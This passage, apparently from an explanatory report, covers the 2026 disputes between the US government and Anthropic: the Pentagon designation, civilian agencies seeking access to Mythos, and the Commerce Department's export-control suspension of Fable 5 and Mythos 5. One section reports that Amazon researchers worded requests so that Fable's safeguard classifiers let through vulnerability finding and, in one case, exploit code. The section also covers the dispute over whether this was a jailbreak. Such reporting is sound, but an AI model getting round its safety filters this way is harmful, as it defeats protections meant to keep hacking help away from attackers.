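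The government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic endangered national security while its officials were arranging to use the company's most powerful model on sensitive systems. Two days after the meeting, Axios reported, citing two sources, that the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service that the Pentagon oversees, was already using Mythos. A policy of keeping Anthropic out of the Pentagon but allowing it into the rest of the government would have been hard to apply to the NSA, which belonged to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community.

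The separation did not resolve the original dispute. Hegseth still wanted all lawful uses allowed, Anthropic still refused to allow two of them, and both lawsuits continued. It was also unclear whether civilian agencies would accept Anthropic's red lines. The one on fully autonomous weapons matters little to the Treasury, but civilian agencies also collect data on Americans, so the one on mass domestic surveillance could affect them.

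Pentagon leaders showed no sign of softening after the meeting, though the White House could keep the dispute away from other departments. In late April, sources told Axios that key Pentagon figures were unwilling to back down, while others in the government wanted a way out of a counterproductive fight, according to *White House drafts guidance to bypass Anthropic's risk flag* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star. On 30 April Hegseth told a Senate committee that "an ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic. The next day the Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI companies, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

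### The two statements

The White House had released its statement by 5:27 that afternoon, when Bloomberg published a summary. Dawn's *White House hosts ‘productive’ visit with Anthropic CEO* (2026), an AFP report, quoted the statement's opening sentence, and Gold and Treene quoted the rest. Washington Examiner's *Trump* (2026) has the fullest version of Anthropic's statement.

| | White House | Anthropic |
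|---|---|---|
| Who met | The White House and Anthropic, with no names | Amodei and "senior administration officials" |
| How it went | "introductory", "productive and constructive" | "productive" |
| Subjects | Collaboration, the challenges of "scaling this technology", and the balance between innovation and safety | Working together on cybersecurity, "America's lead in the AI race" and AI safety |
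| What comes next | More dialogue, and similar talks with other leading AI companies | More discussions |
| The Pentagon, the designation and the lawsuits | No mention | No mention |

Both sides called the meeting productive, talked about safety and said they wanted to continue. Neither named Mythos, although Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026) describes the phrase "scaling this technology" as an apparent reference to it. The friendly tone was notable because Trump had promised seven weeks earlier never to do business with Anthropic again. But officials often call a meeting productive when it has produced nothing they can announce, so the word doesn't show that anyone changed position.

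The silence about the designation is more informative. Anthropic was suing to overturn it and had hired Ballard to work on Pentagon procurement, so it would have had a strong reason to hint at any White House offer to intervene, though a confidential promise is possible. The silence fits the reported agreement to keep the subject separate.

"Introductory" was an odd word for this meeting, because Amodei had met administration officials in December and had recently spoken with Bessent. About a week before the Mythos announcement, Bessent and Vice President JD Vance also held a call on AI security with Amodei and the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to a CNBC report summarised in Awesome Capital's *Axios* (2026). The word may have been accurate for Wiles, who was new to the subject. It was also useful, because it lowered expectations of a deal and made the visit sound less like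 a negotiation with a company that was suing the government.

The promise to hold similar talks with other companies also presented Anthropic as one of several AI developers the White House needed to consult, and avoided the impression that the company had won special treatment by resisting the Pentagon. The promise was practical too, because if rivals were only months behind, as Jack Clark believed, an arrangement that covered only Anthropic would soon have been out of date.

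The two sides treated safety a little differently. The White House described a balance between safety and innovation, as if more of one might mean less of the other, while Anthropic listed safety and America's lead in AI as goals both sides shared. Amodei may sincerely believe in both goals, but the company had plainly chosen priorities the administration could share. Anthropic did not mention surveillance or autonomous weapons, the two subjects they had fallen out over.

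Neither side announced an agreement. Before the meeting, two sources had told Axios that a deal giving government agencies access to Mythos could come soon, and some later headlines suggested that a settlement with the Pentagon was close. When Reuters asked Anthropic for comment the following Tuesday, the company referred to its Friday statement, according to Internazionale's *Trump says Anthropic is ‘shaping up,’ open to deal with Pentagon* (2026).

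### The charge that Anthropic was exploiting Mythos

Some officials thought the White House was falling for a tactic. One told Axios that Anthropic was "using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government" and was succeeding.

This view has some merit. Anthropic had been warning officials privately since at least March, while paying lobbyists to help with the Pentagon dispute. Amodei got the meeting because of Mythos, after seven weeks of argument over contract terms had failed to get him one, and Anthropic presumably noticed that.

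But the official more or less conceded that the danger was real by calling Mythos a "cyber weapon". The best reply to the official is that others, including AISI, had already tested the model. Even Sacks took the danger seriously. According to Axios, parts of the intelligence community and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency were already testing Mythos when Amodei arrived, so they could judge it without relying on his word.

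Anthropic could therefore have been both seeking influence and telling the truth. If the model was as capable as these tests indicated, officials needed to deal with Anthropic, whatever its motives. The objection is stronger as a warning about what to give Anthropic in return. Good evidence that Mythos could break into computers was a reason to use it for defence, but it did not settle who should decide how the military uses AI.

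Another official, anonymous like the hostile one, told Axios that "every agency except" the Department of War wanted to use Anthropic. That was probably an exaggeration, but it helps explain why the complaints had reached the chief of staff.

### Trump's remarks

Trump was in Arizona on the day of the visit. After he landed in Phoenix, a reporter asked whether Anthropic had had a meeting at the White House. "Who?" he replied. The reporter repeated the name, and Trump shrugged and said "I have no idea", according to Gizmodo.

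Trump's answer leaves it unclear whether he didn't know about the meeting or preferred not to discuss it. If he didn't know, his chief of staff and Treasury secretary had begun, without involving him, to repair relations with a company he had publicly banned. If he did know, he was keeping his distance from talks that might fail.

By Tuesday 21 April, Trump was happy to discuss the meeting. In a telephone interview transcribed by CNBC (2026), Andrew Ross Sorkin asked him why the government had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the NSA and other agencies were reportedly using Claude. Trump said Anthropic's people were very smart but had "started telling our military how to operate". He said they tended to be "radical left", "but we get along with them". He mentioned "some very good talks" at the White House a few days earlier and said, "I think they're shaping up."

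Sorkin then asked whether there would be a deal to let the Defense Department use Anthropic. "It's possible," Trump said. "We want the smartest people." He immediately added that the government had replaced Anthropic in the meantime, and praised Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Senate Democrats' transcript of the interview, *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), omits the words "It's possible," but CNBC included them and Reuters quoted them.

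Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says US Will Get Along With Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026) called this a stark reversal in tone. In February Trump had called Anthropic's leaders "Leftwing nut jobs". His new remarks showed officials that they could deal with the company without defying him. But he did not mention withdrawing his February order or the designation, and when asked directly about a deal, he said only that it was "possible", without giving terms or a date. His phrase "shaping up" also implied that Anthropic was the side that had to improve.

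When Sorkin asked about a formal finding that Anthropic endangered national security, Trump complained about a supplier giving orders to the military. He did not claim that Anthropic's software was insecure or open to sabotage. He then said the company could be "of great use".

Because Trump said "we had some very good talks with them", Howley (2026) mistakenly reported in *Trump administration, Anthropic may be close to deal on Pentagon standoff* that Anthropic representatives had met Trump himself. None of the accounts from people familiar with the meeting list him as present, and on the day of the meeting he claimed to know nothing about it. His first one-on-one meeting with Amodei was a dinner in September, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Goddard (2026) in *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO*.

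In an early Reuters story on the interview, *Trump says Anthropic is 'shaping up,' open to deal with Pentagon*, Bogage made a more misleading error, writing that Trump had blacklisted Anthropic in February over the risk from Mythos. Anthropic did not announce Mythos until April, and the White House had started talking to the company again because of the new model.

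## Efforts to let civilian agencies use Anthropic's models

In April 2026 civilian agencies wanted both ordinary Claude and Mythos from Anthropic. Many had used ordinary Claude, a commercial product, until the February ban, and they could buy it again once a court had suspended that ban. Mythos was harder to get because Anthropic chose who received it, and agencies were asking the White House whether they were allowed to accept it. Most of the official effort around the visit concerned Mythos, but by the end of the year agencies had made much more progress in getting ordinary Claude.

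### Who was testing Mythos

Civilian departments had a practical reason to want Mythos. The Energy Department helps protect the electric grid and the Treasury helps protect the financial system, and both could use the model to look for weaknesses before attackers found them. On the eve of the visit, an administration official told Axios that all the intelligence agencies used Anthropic's products, and that a department worried about a Chinese attack on the grid did not care about the Pentagon's dispute over contract terms.

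The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had perhaps the most obvious claim to use Anthropic's models, because it defends civilian government networks and advises the operators of banks, power plants and other essential services. A company official confirmed that Anthropic had briefed CISA but would not say whether it had also briefed the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

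On the day of the visit, Axios listed CISA among the agencies testing Mythos. That was apparently a mistake, because four days later two sources told Axios that CISA did not have the model. CISA officials could therefore judge Mythos only from Anthropic's briefings and other people's tests. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, but Axios could not establish whether turmoil at the agency had slowed the agency's efforts to get access.

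Other parts of the government were ahead of CISA. CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos, and the NSA was using it. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was negotiating wider access for civilian agencies.

### The email of 14 April

On Tuesday 14 April, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at OMB, emailed the technology and cybersecurity chiefs of Cabinet departments under the subject line "Mythos Model Access". He told them that OMB was working with AI companies and the intelligence community on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies", according to a Bloomberg report in the Miami Herald, *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*. The recipients included officials at Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice, State and even the Pentagon.

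Barbaccia said officials could expect more information "in the coming weeks", but he did not commit to giving any agency the model, set a date or explain how agencies might use it. He also did not explain "modified", which could have meant a version with weaker hacking abilities or one with closer monitoring.

OMB played down Barbaccia's email. On the Friday of the visit, a spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'* that there were no policy changes and that OMB had no policy process under way on the matter. Barbaccia may have been discussing technical safeguards with suppliers before anyone had started to write a policy, in which case his email and the spokesperson's statement were both accurate. But the email did not grant agencies access, as some headlines had suggested it did.

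### The draft executive action

By the last week of April, White House officials were drafting an executive action on the government's use of AI that could also wind down the fight with Anthropic, two sources told Axios. They invited companies from several industries to "table reads" to go through possible guidance, some of which could have reversed an OMB directive against using Anthropic in the government. An industry source gave a similar account in Government Executive's *White House is drafting plans to permit federal Anthropic use*. The White House said that any policy announcement would come from the president and that everything else was speculation.

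The plan relied on the designation being separate from the ban on civilian use. In April, the designation kept Anthropic only out of Pentagon contracts. The court had suspended the civilian ban, but only while the case continued. If the government won its appeal, an agency that had installed Mythos in the meantime might have had to remove it. New guidance would have given agencies permission that didn't depend on a judge, without requiring Hegseth to withdraw anything.

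One of Axios' sources said the aim was to "save face and bring em back in". Saving face mattered because Trump and Hegseth had committed themselves so publicly. Agencies wanted Mythos soon, and a plan that needed Hegseth's agreement could have stalled indefinitely.

A simpler alternative was to withdraw the designation. If the Treasury could safely run Anthropic's most powerful model on its own networks, the finding that the company threatened national security was probably wrong. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the NSA, told reporters that he did not think the designation was accurate and was uncomfortable with the government going without part of the nation's capability. Nakasone sat on the board of OpenAI, which stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, so his opinion is hard to attribute to self-interest.

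Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that the trouble came from making policy through contracts. The agency that negotiates a contract in effect sets policy for the whole administration, she said, and other agencies then seek exemptions because they do not want to live with "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon".

The critics had the better argument about consistency, but withdrawing the designation would not have been enough. Civilian agencies would still have needed relief from Trump's order, and the Pentagon and Anthropic would have resumed their dispute over "all lawful uses". The White House's route was quicker for the agencies.

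### The Pentagon's own use of Anthropic's models

The NSA was the most awkward case because it is part of the Pentagon. Anthropic had not publicly named most of the organisations with access to Mythos, and a source told Axios that the NSA was among those unnamed. One source also said the model was used more widely within the Defense Department. Axios could not establish how the NSA used it.

The rest of the Pentagon was also still using Claude, as Trump's six-month phase-out allowed. This included highly sensitive military systems, where Claude ran without the latest updates and under older terms of service that both sides thought too restrictive. Anthropic had offered during the talks to drop all but two of its restrictions, but the Pentagon rejected those two and so remained on the older, stricter terms.

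The phase-out does not explain the use of Mythos, which Anthropic announced more than five weeks after the ban. A better defence is that the NSA's work includes studying hacking tools, and it can examine one without trusting the company that made it. Emil Michael mainly feared that a supplier might withdraw its model in the middle of an operation, and an interruption would not ruin a search for software flaws. But this defence implies that Anthropic was a risk only for certain uses, a much narrower claim than the "unacceptable national security threat" in Michael's memorandum. In August, Judge Lin cited official use of Mythos when she concluded that the government's security concerns were not sincere, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

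On 23 June, however, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some of the NSA could no longer use Mythos 5, the newer model. According to *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (Edwards, 2026), Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 on its own platforms and cloud services at the start of July, after the government lifted separate export controls. It is unclear whether the NSA staff who had lost access regained it then.

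### What Trump signed in June

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters. He signed a narrower version on 2 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

This was probably the executive action that officials were drafting in April, but it did not do what the table reads had suggested it would. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention Anthropic, the designation, the February ban or the OMB directive.

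One clause of the order concerned agencies' access to models like Mythos. Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and other guidance that would, among other things, make cybersecurity tools easier to obtain, including "where appropriate, covered frontier models". A covered frontier model is one whose hacking abilities pass a threshold in classified tests, and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Mythos was an obvious candidate. The clause covered federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of essential services such as rural hospitals and community banks. As of June, however, it established access only as a goal. The words "where appropriate" left the decision for later, and the order did not settle whether Anthropic was an acceptable supplier.

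Trump signed a second document on 5 June, a memorandum for the military, the intelligence agencies and other users of national security systems. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) directs them to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay" and to buy from several suppliers. It also tells them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. One of these policies bars companies from having the ability to block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or to alter it materially without the government's approval.

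Many people took the termination clause as a response to the Anthropic dispute, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. How well the clause fits Anthropic is debatable. Lin found that the company has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, so it could not have switched Claude off when a red line was crossed. But the government could argue that a contract forbidding a lawful use is itself a way to prevent that use. On surveillance, the memorandum is closer to the Pentagon's position. It rules out "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, while Amodei had mostly objected to surveillance that the law allows.

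Agency heads can waive the termination rule for up to a year if national security requires it. The memorandum lists testing, sharing intelligence about threats and other critical work as possible reasons, and requires a written report to two White House advisers within 30 days. A waiver would let the NSA keep using Mythos while the Pentagon kept its designation in place. It is not publicly known whether any agency has granted a waiver for Anthropic.

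The memorandum did not cover civilian departments' everyday systems, so it neither stopped the departments from using Claude nor gave them the clear permission they were waiting for.

### The wait for guidance

Eight weeks after Barbaccia's email, many agencies still had no instructions. In Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026), five people familiar with the matter described frustration, mostly with the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross led. One said there was a "general prohibition" on dealing further with Anthropic and that agencies were "arbitrarily blocked" while private companies used Mythos. Another said nobody had briefed them on the model. Anthropic had itself briefed agencies' chief information officers in early May, and some officials were asking private companies for help.

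One of the five was more sympathetic to Cairncross's office, which had apparently lobbied for wider access in some cases. That person also warned that Mythos was "not some magical silver bullet", because agency staff would still have to confirm each flaw and decide what to do about it. An agency already behind on repairs would gain little from a longer list of flaws. This was a reason to introduce the model carefully, but it did not address the officials' complaint that they had heard nothing.

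CISA got Mythos around 10 June, nearly eight weeks after the visit. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that the agency had full access, although Barbaccia had written about a modified version. The White House had not set clear rules for how CISA should use it. According to an inside source in a report summarised by CPO Magazine, a CISA team that tests other agencies' defences then began scanning government software and found a "large number" of vulnerabilities. The government has not confirmed this, and the source gave few details about which agencies the team had checked.

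CISA is the clearest example of a civilian agency that initially lacked access to Mythos and later used it. The Treasury had been seeking the model since before the visit, but it is unclear whether the department ever received it. CISA's deadline for issuing guidance under the executive order was at the start of July, and it is unclear whether the agency produced anything on access to frontier models. By early December, there was no public sign that OMB had issued the guidance on Anthropic that companies had discussed at the table reads.

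### Ordinary Claude returns

Agencies resumed buying Claude without waiting for that guidance. In May and July, the Federal Communications Commission signed orders for it through Carahsoft, which resells technology to the government. The Energy Department's top technology official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" Claude.

Senior officials still disagreed in public about whether Anthropic was back in favour. On 2 September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the company and the government were "in tune together". The next day Michael posted that Anthropic "is still a designated supply chain risk" at the Pentagon and among its contractors. Simona Grossi, a law professor who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, thought these mixed signals might lead other businesses to avoid the company for fear of becoming the administration's next target.

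The following week Anthropic made Fable 5.1, then its latest model, available on Claude for Government, its service for public agencies. Any agency that needs FedRAMP High, a demanding federal security standard for cloud services, could use it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026). Teresa Carlson, a former Microsoft and Amazon executive, announced the release. Anthropic had hired her to run its public-sector business after its clashes with the administration. She said the company had worked "very closely with the White House" to release its models quickly, and that Mythos would become available on classified systems. Civilian agencies could now use a newer model than the one they had asked about in April, though Fable's safeguards make it less suitable than Mythos for finding security flaws.

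The Department of Health and Human Services went furthest in admitting that it needed Claude. It had given all its staff the model in December 2025, but after the February ban the department's Food and Drug Administration began moving its Elsa chatbot to Google's Gemini. On 19 October the department announced that it intended to give Anthropic a temporary contract without competition and hold an open competition later. It argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis. Tillipman doubted this, saying in FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) that these were fairly general chatbot services and that the notice amounted to an admission of dependence. Elsa's move to Gemini supports her doubts, since it suggests that the department could change suppliers when it had to.

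The General Services Administration (GSA), which had suspended Claude in February, was by now negotiating prices for it. Agencies could get Claude for $1 per user through the GSA's OneGov programme, which arranges government-wide discounts. Anthropic extended that offer from the end of September to 31 October (Will, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, 2026). Four days before it expired, the GSA and Anthropic announced a replacement, under which agencies pay for the amount of text the models process, at a 40% discount and with no minimum purchase (FedScoop, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026).

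OpenAI had switched to similar pricing a month earlier, so Anthropic was treated much like a competitor that had never fallen out with the government. The change will probably make Claude more expensive for agencies that use it heavily, and analysts warned that costs under such contracts are hard to predict. The announced terms were about price, so it is unclear whether civilian agencies also accepted Anthropic's ban on the mass surveillance of Americans.

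## How the administration limited who could use Anthropic's models

While federal agencies were trying to get Anthropic's models, the White House was trying to limit who else could use them. Twelve days after the visit, news broke that officials opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. In June the Commerce Department went further and forced the company's two newest models off the market for more than two weeks.

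### The April objection to more Mythos users

About 50 organisations had access to Mythos in late April, and Anthropic proposed adding about 70 more. The Wall Street Journal reported on 29 April that the White House opposed the plan. Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that an administration official confirmed this to Bloomberg that night.

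AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* summarised officials' two reasons for opposing the expansion. One was security, since each additional organisation was another place from which the model could leak. A small group in a private online forum had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release.

The other reason was that officials feared 70 more heavy users would leave too little computing capacity for the government, since every request to a large model uses scarce, expensive chips. The NSA was already using Mythos, and The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* took this to be the use officials wanted to protect. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was having "collaborative conversations" with the government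 about giving others access.

Neither side gave figures to support its claim about capacity. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was considering a new round of fundraising partly to pay for running Mythos at scale, so the worry had some basis. It was still an odd worry for this government, because officials were asking for priority access to a product from a company Trump had ordered them to drop.

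Officials told Anthropic that they disagreed with its plan, but the reports mention no order, statute or penalty behind the objection. Anthropic could have gone ahead, but that same week the White House was drafting the executive action that might have let the company back into government.

Anthropic negotiated instead. In the following weeks, it gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. The original plan would have stopped at 120 members, but the new total was about 200, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

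The gap between 111 and 150 caused trouble with the administration. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cited a Washington Post report that Anthropic showed officials its list, then disclosed that about 50 other organisations already had access. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, the country's largest wireless carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. Anthropic cut off the company's access after the White House told it to. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it with China.

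The Post, citing anonymous sources, reported that this episode damaged trust in Anthropic among national security officials, and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before the company launched its next models. Gizmodo pointed out that the newspaper belongs to Jeff Bezos, the executive chairman of Amazon, whose role in the June crackdown was by then drawing criticism.

### Fable 5 and Amazon's report

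On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. It also released Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to everyone. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that any request they let through would probably be harmless.

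Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Yet officials had reason to be nervous about Fable, because a week before the launch Anthropic had written in its Glasswing announcement that it had "yet to develop" safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities.

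Amazon's researchers tested Fable within days of the launch. They worded their requests in a way that got it to identify software vulnerabilities its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the findings.

According to Herrera and Nolan, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that a source told Politico instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable. At least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning,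 according to Axios.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a lot to lose from a crackdown. Jassy's remark about other companies' models suggests he may not have wanted action against Anthropic alone. But he had taken his concern to an official who was already alarmed by Mythos.

### The calls of 12 June

Accounts of the next day differ. Officials said they spent hours on Friday morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, who was still an adviser, wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or pull Fable, and that Amodei had refused. Politico reported that Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident", and that a pause would have avoided everything that followed.

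An Anthropic source told the same outlet that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Another source said the company had no earlier warning that officials saw Fable as a threat. Amodei and his colleagues argued in the calls that Amazon's technique was simple, worked on other models and exposed no flaw in Fable's safety systems.

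The two sides disagree about when they started talking and how much officials explained, but both say the government asked Anthropic to withdraw the models and Anthropic did not. Anthropic knew more than its complaint about missing details implies. Amazon had already told it about the finding, and by that night it had reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order, though it had to guess because the formal order did not describe the threat.

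That order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. A US official later told Axios that Lutnick had phoned Amodei, on Trump's instructions, to warn him it was coming. Amodei called back that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Both models were off by about 10 p.m.

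### How an order about foreigners affected everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person was, but did not mention Americans. It threatened civil and criminal penalties.

Export controls restrict the sending of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. They also apply inside the United States. The law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as exporting it to that person's own country, because they could take the knowledge home. The regulations call this a deemed export. If a chip company shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats the designs as exported to India. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt.

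The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually writes export rules that apply to everyone, but it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Such a letter privately tells one company that it immediately needs a licence for certain transactions. BIS had used these letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models).

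Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It already prohibited access from China, but it could not tell a British user in Boston from an American one. Many people also reach Claude through other companies' products, which pass requests along automatically. Greenberg Traurig explained that those companies might also have to check their own staff and contractors. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic switched both models off for everybody but kept its older models running.

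The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) warned that this might shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Politicians abroad complained that an American official could switch off software their countries relied on. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals and companies in the UK had been using Fable.

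### Whether the danger was real

Sacks said the technique made a "cyber weapon" operable. An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks. Officials thought no other company's models surpassed Mythos's level, so they did not plan to restrict them.

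Loveless gave the lawyer's case for haste in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. A cautious government stops the export first and settles the technical merits later, because a mistaken suspension costs a company money and can end in a day, while a successful attack on a bank or power grid may do permanent damage. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the technique. This would have been a good reason to hurry, but Semafor could not tell what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

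Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow, that the technique amounted to a request for ordinary defensive help, and that the flaws it turned up were minor and already known. The company later tested other models on the same material. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested, including Anthropic's small, inexpensive Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

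Some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and wrote "It's not a jailbreak", arguing that defenders need AI to answer such questions (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). Anthropic had given her the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

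Anthropic has much better evidence than the government on Amazon's particular finding. It named the models it tested and what each could do, while the government has said only that it ran its own tests. Officials could still reasonably fear that one gap in Fable's safeguards meant there were others, and that somebody might find one leading to abilities weaker models lack. Anthropic's comparison cannot rule this out, but no company could remove that fear completely. Anthropic said at the launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and many security experts think the same of all current models. If a single narrow bypass were enough for a recall, no comparable model could stay on sale.

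Amazon's report also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which went only to vetted organisations. Mythos 5 had looser safeguards by design, so a hole in Fable's filters made no difference to those organisations. Officials may have wanted to control the underlying model in both its forms. They may also have had in mind the foreign organisations on Anthropic's Glasswing list, which would fit the Post's report that the NSA wanted export controls before Fable came out.

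### Doubts about the legal authority

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework, unlike the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation. He gave this view before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay that drew on the letter, was more doubtful about the order's legal basis.

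The main difficulty is that Fable's users never receive its weights, the billions of numbers that make the model work. The weights are clearly technology, and sending someone a copy would probably be an export, but they stay on Anthropic's servers while people use the model. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, apparently because members thought existing law did not cover it.

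Commerce could respond that using a model reveals some of its technology. In distillation, a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic had itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compared distillation with reverse engineering. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers should not count as a release of the model's technology just because a rival might use them to distil it.

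Rozenshtein suggested another argument, that some of the model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. But that would more naturally support limits on dangerous answers than a ban on all foreign use. To justify the wider ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.

The regulation Lutnick cited was also a poor fit for the order. It concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to citizens of every foreign country. The letter did not explain what military-intelligence use Fable made possible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

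Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published them as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The members asked whether his department had followed the steps the law requires before it controls an emerging technology, including consulting other agencies and giving public notice. They also asked whether other models had the same ability and what it would take to lift the order.

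Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly defended the decision at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said no interagency review had taken place and that letters of this kind did not need one. Asked about Jassy, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

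No court ruled on these limits. Legion LegalTech, a company that used the models, sued on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, its lawyers noted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

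### How access returned

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. A US official told Axios that the engineers wanted to prove the problem was already solved, but CAISI and the NSA found the changes inadequate and asked for more. By Tuesday the first round of talks had ended with the controls still in place.

The next day Trump and Amodei both attended a discussion between national leaders and technology executives at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. Sam Altman of OpenAI sat beside Trump. Amodei sat across the table, next to the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" in how they regulated AI. Trump told reporters afterwards that negotiations with Anthropic were "going fine", according to Holland (2026), in *Trump says negotiations with Anthropic are ‘going fine’*.

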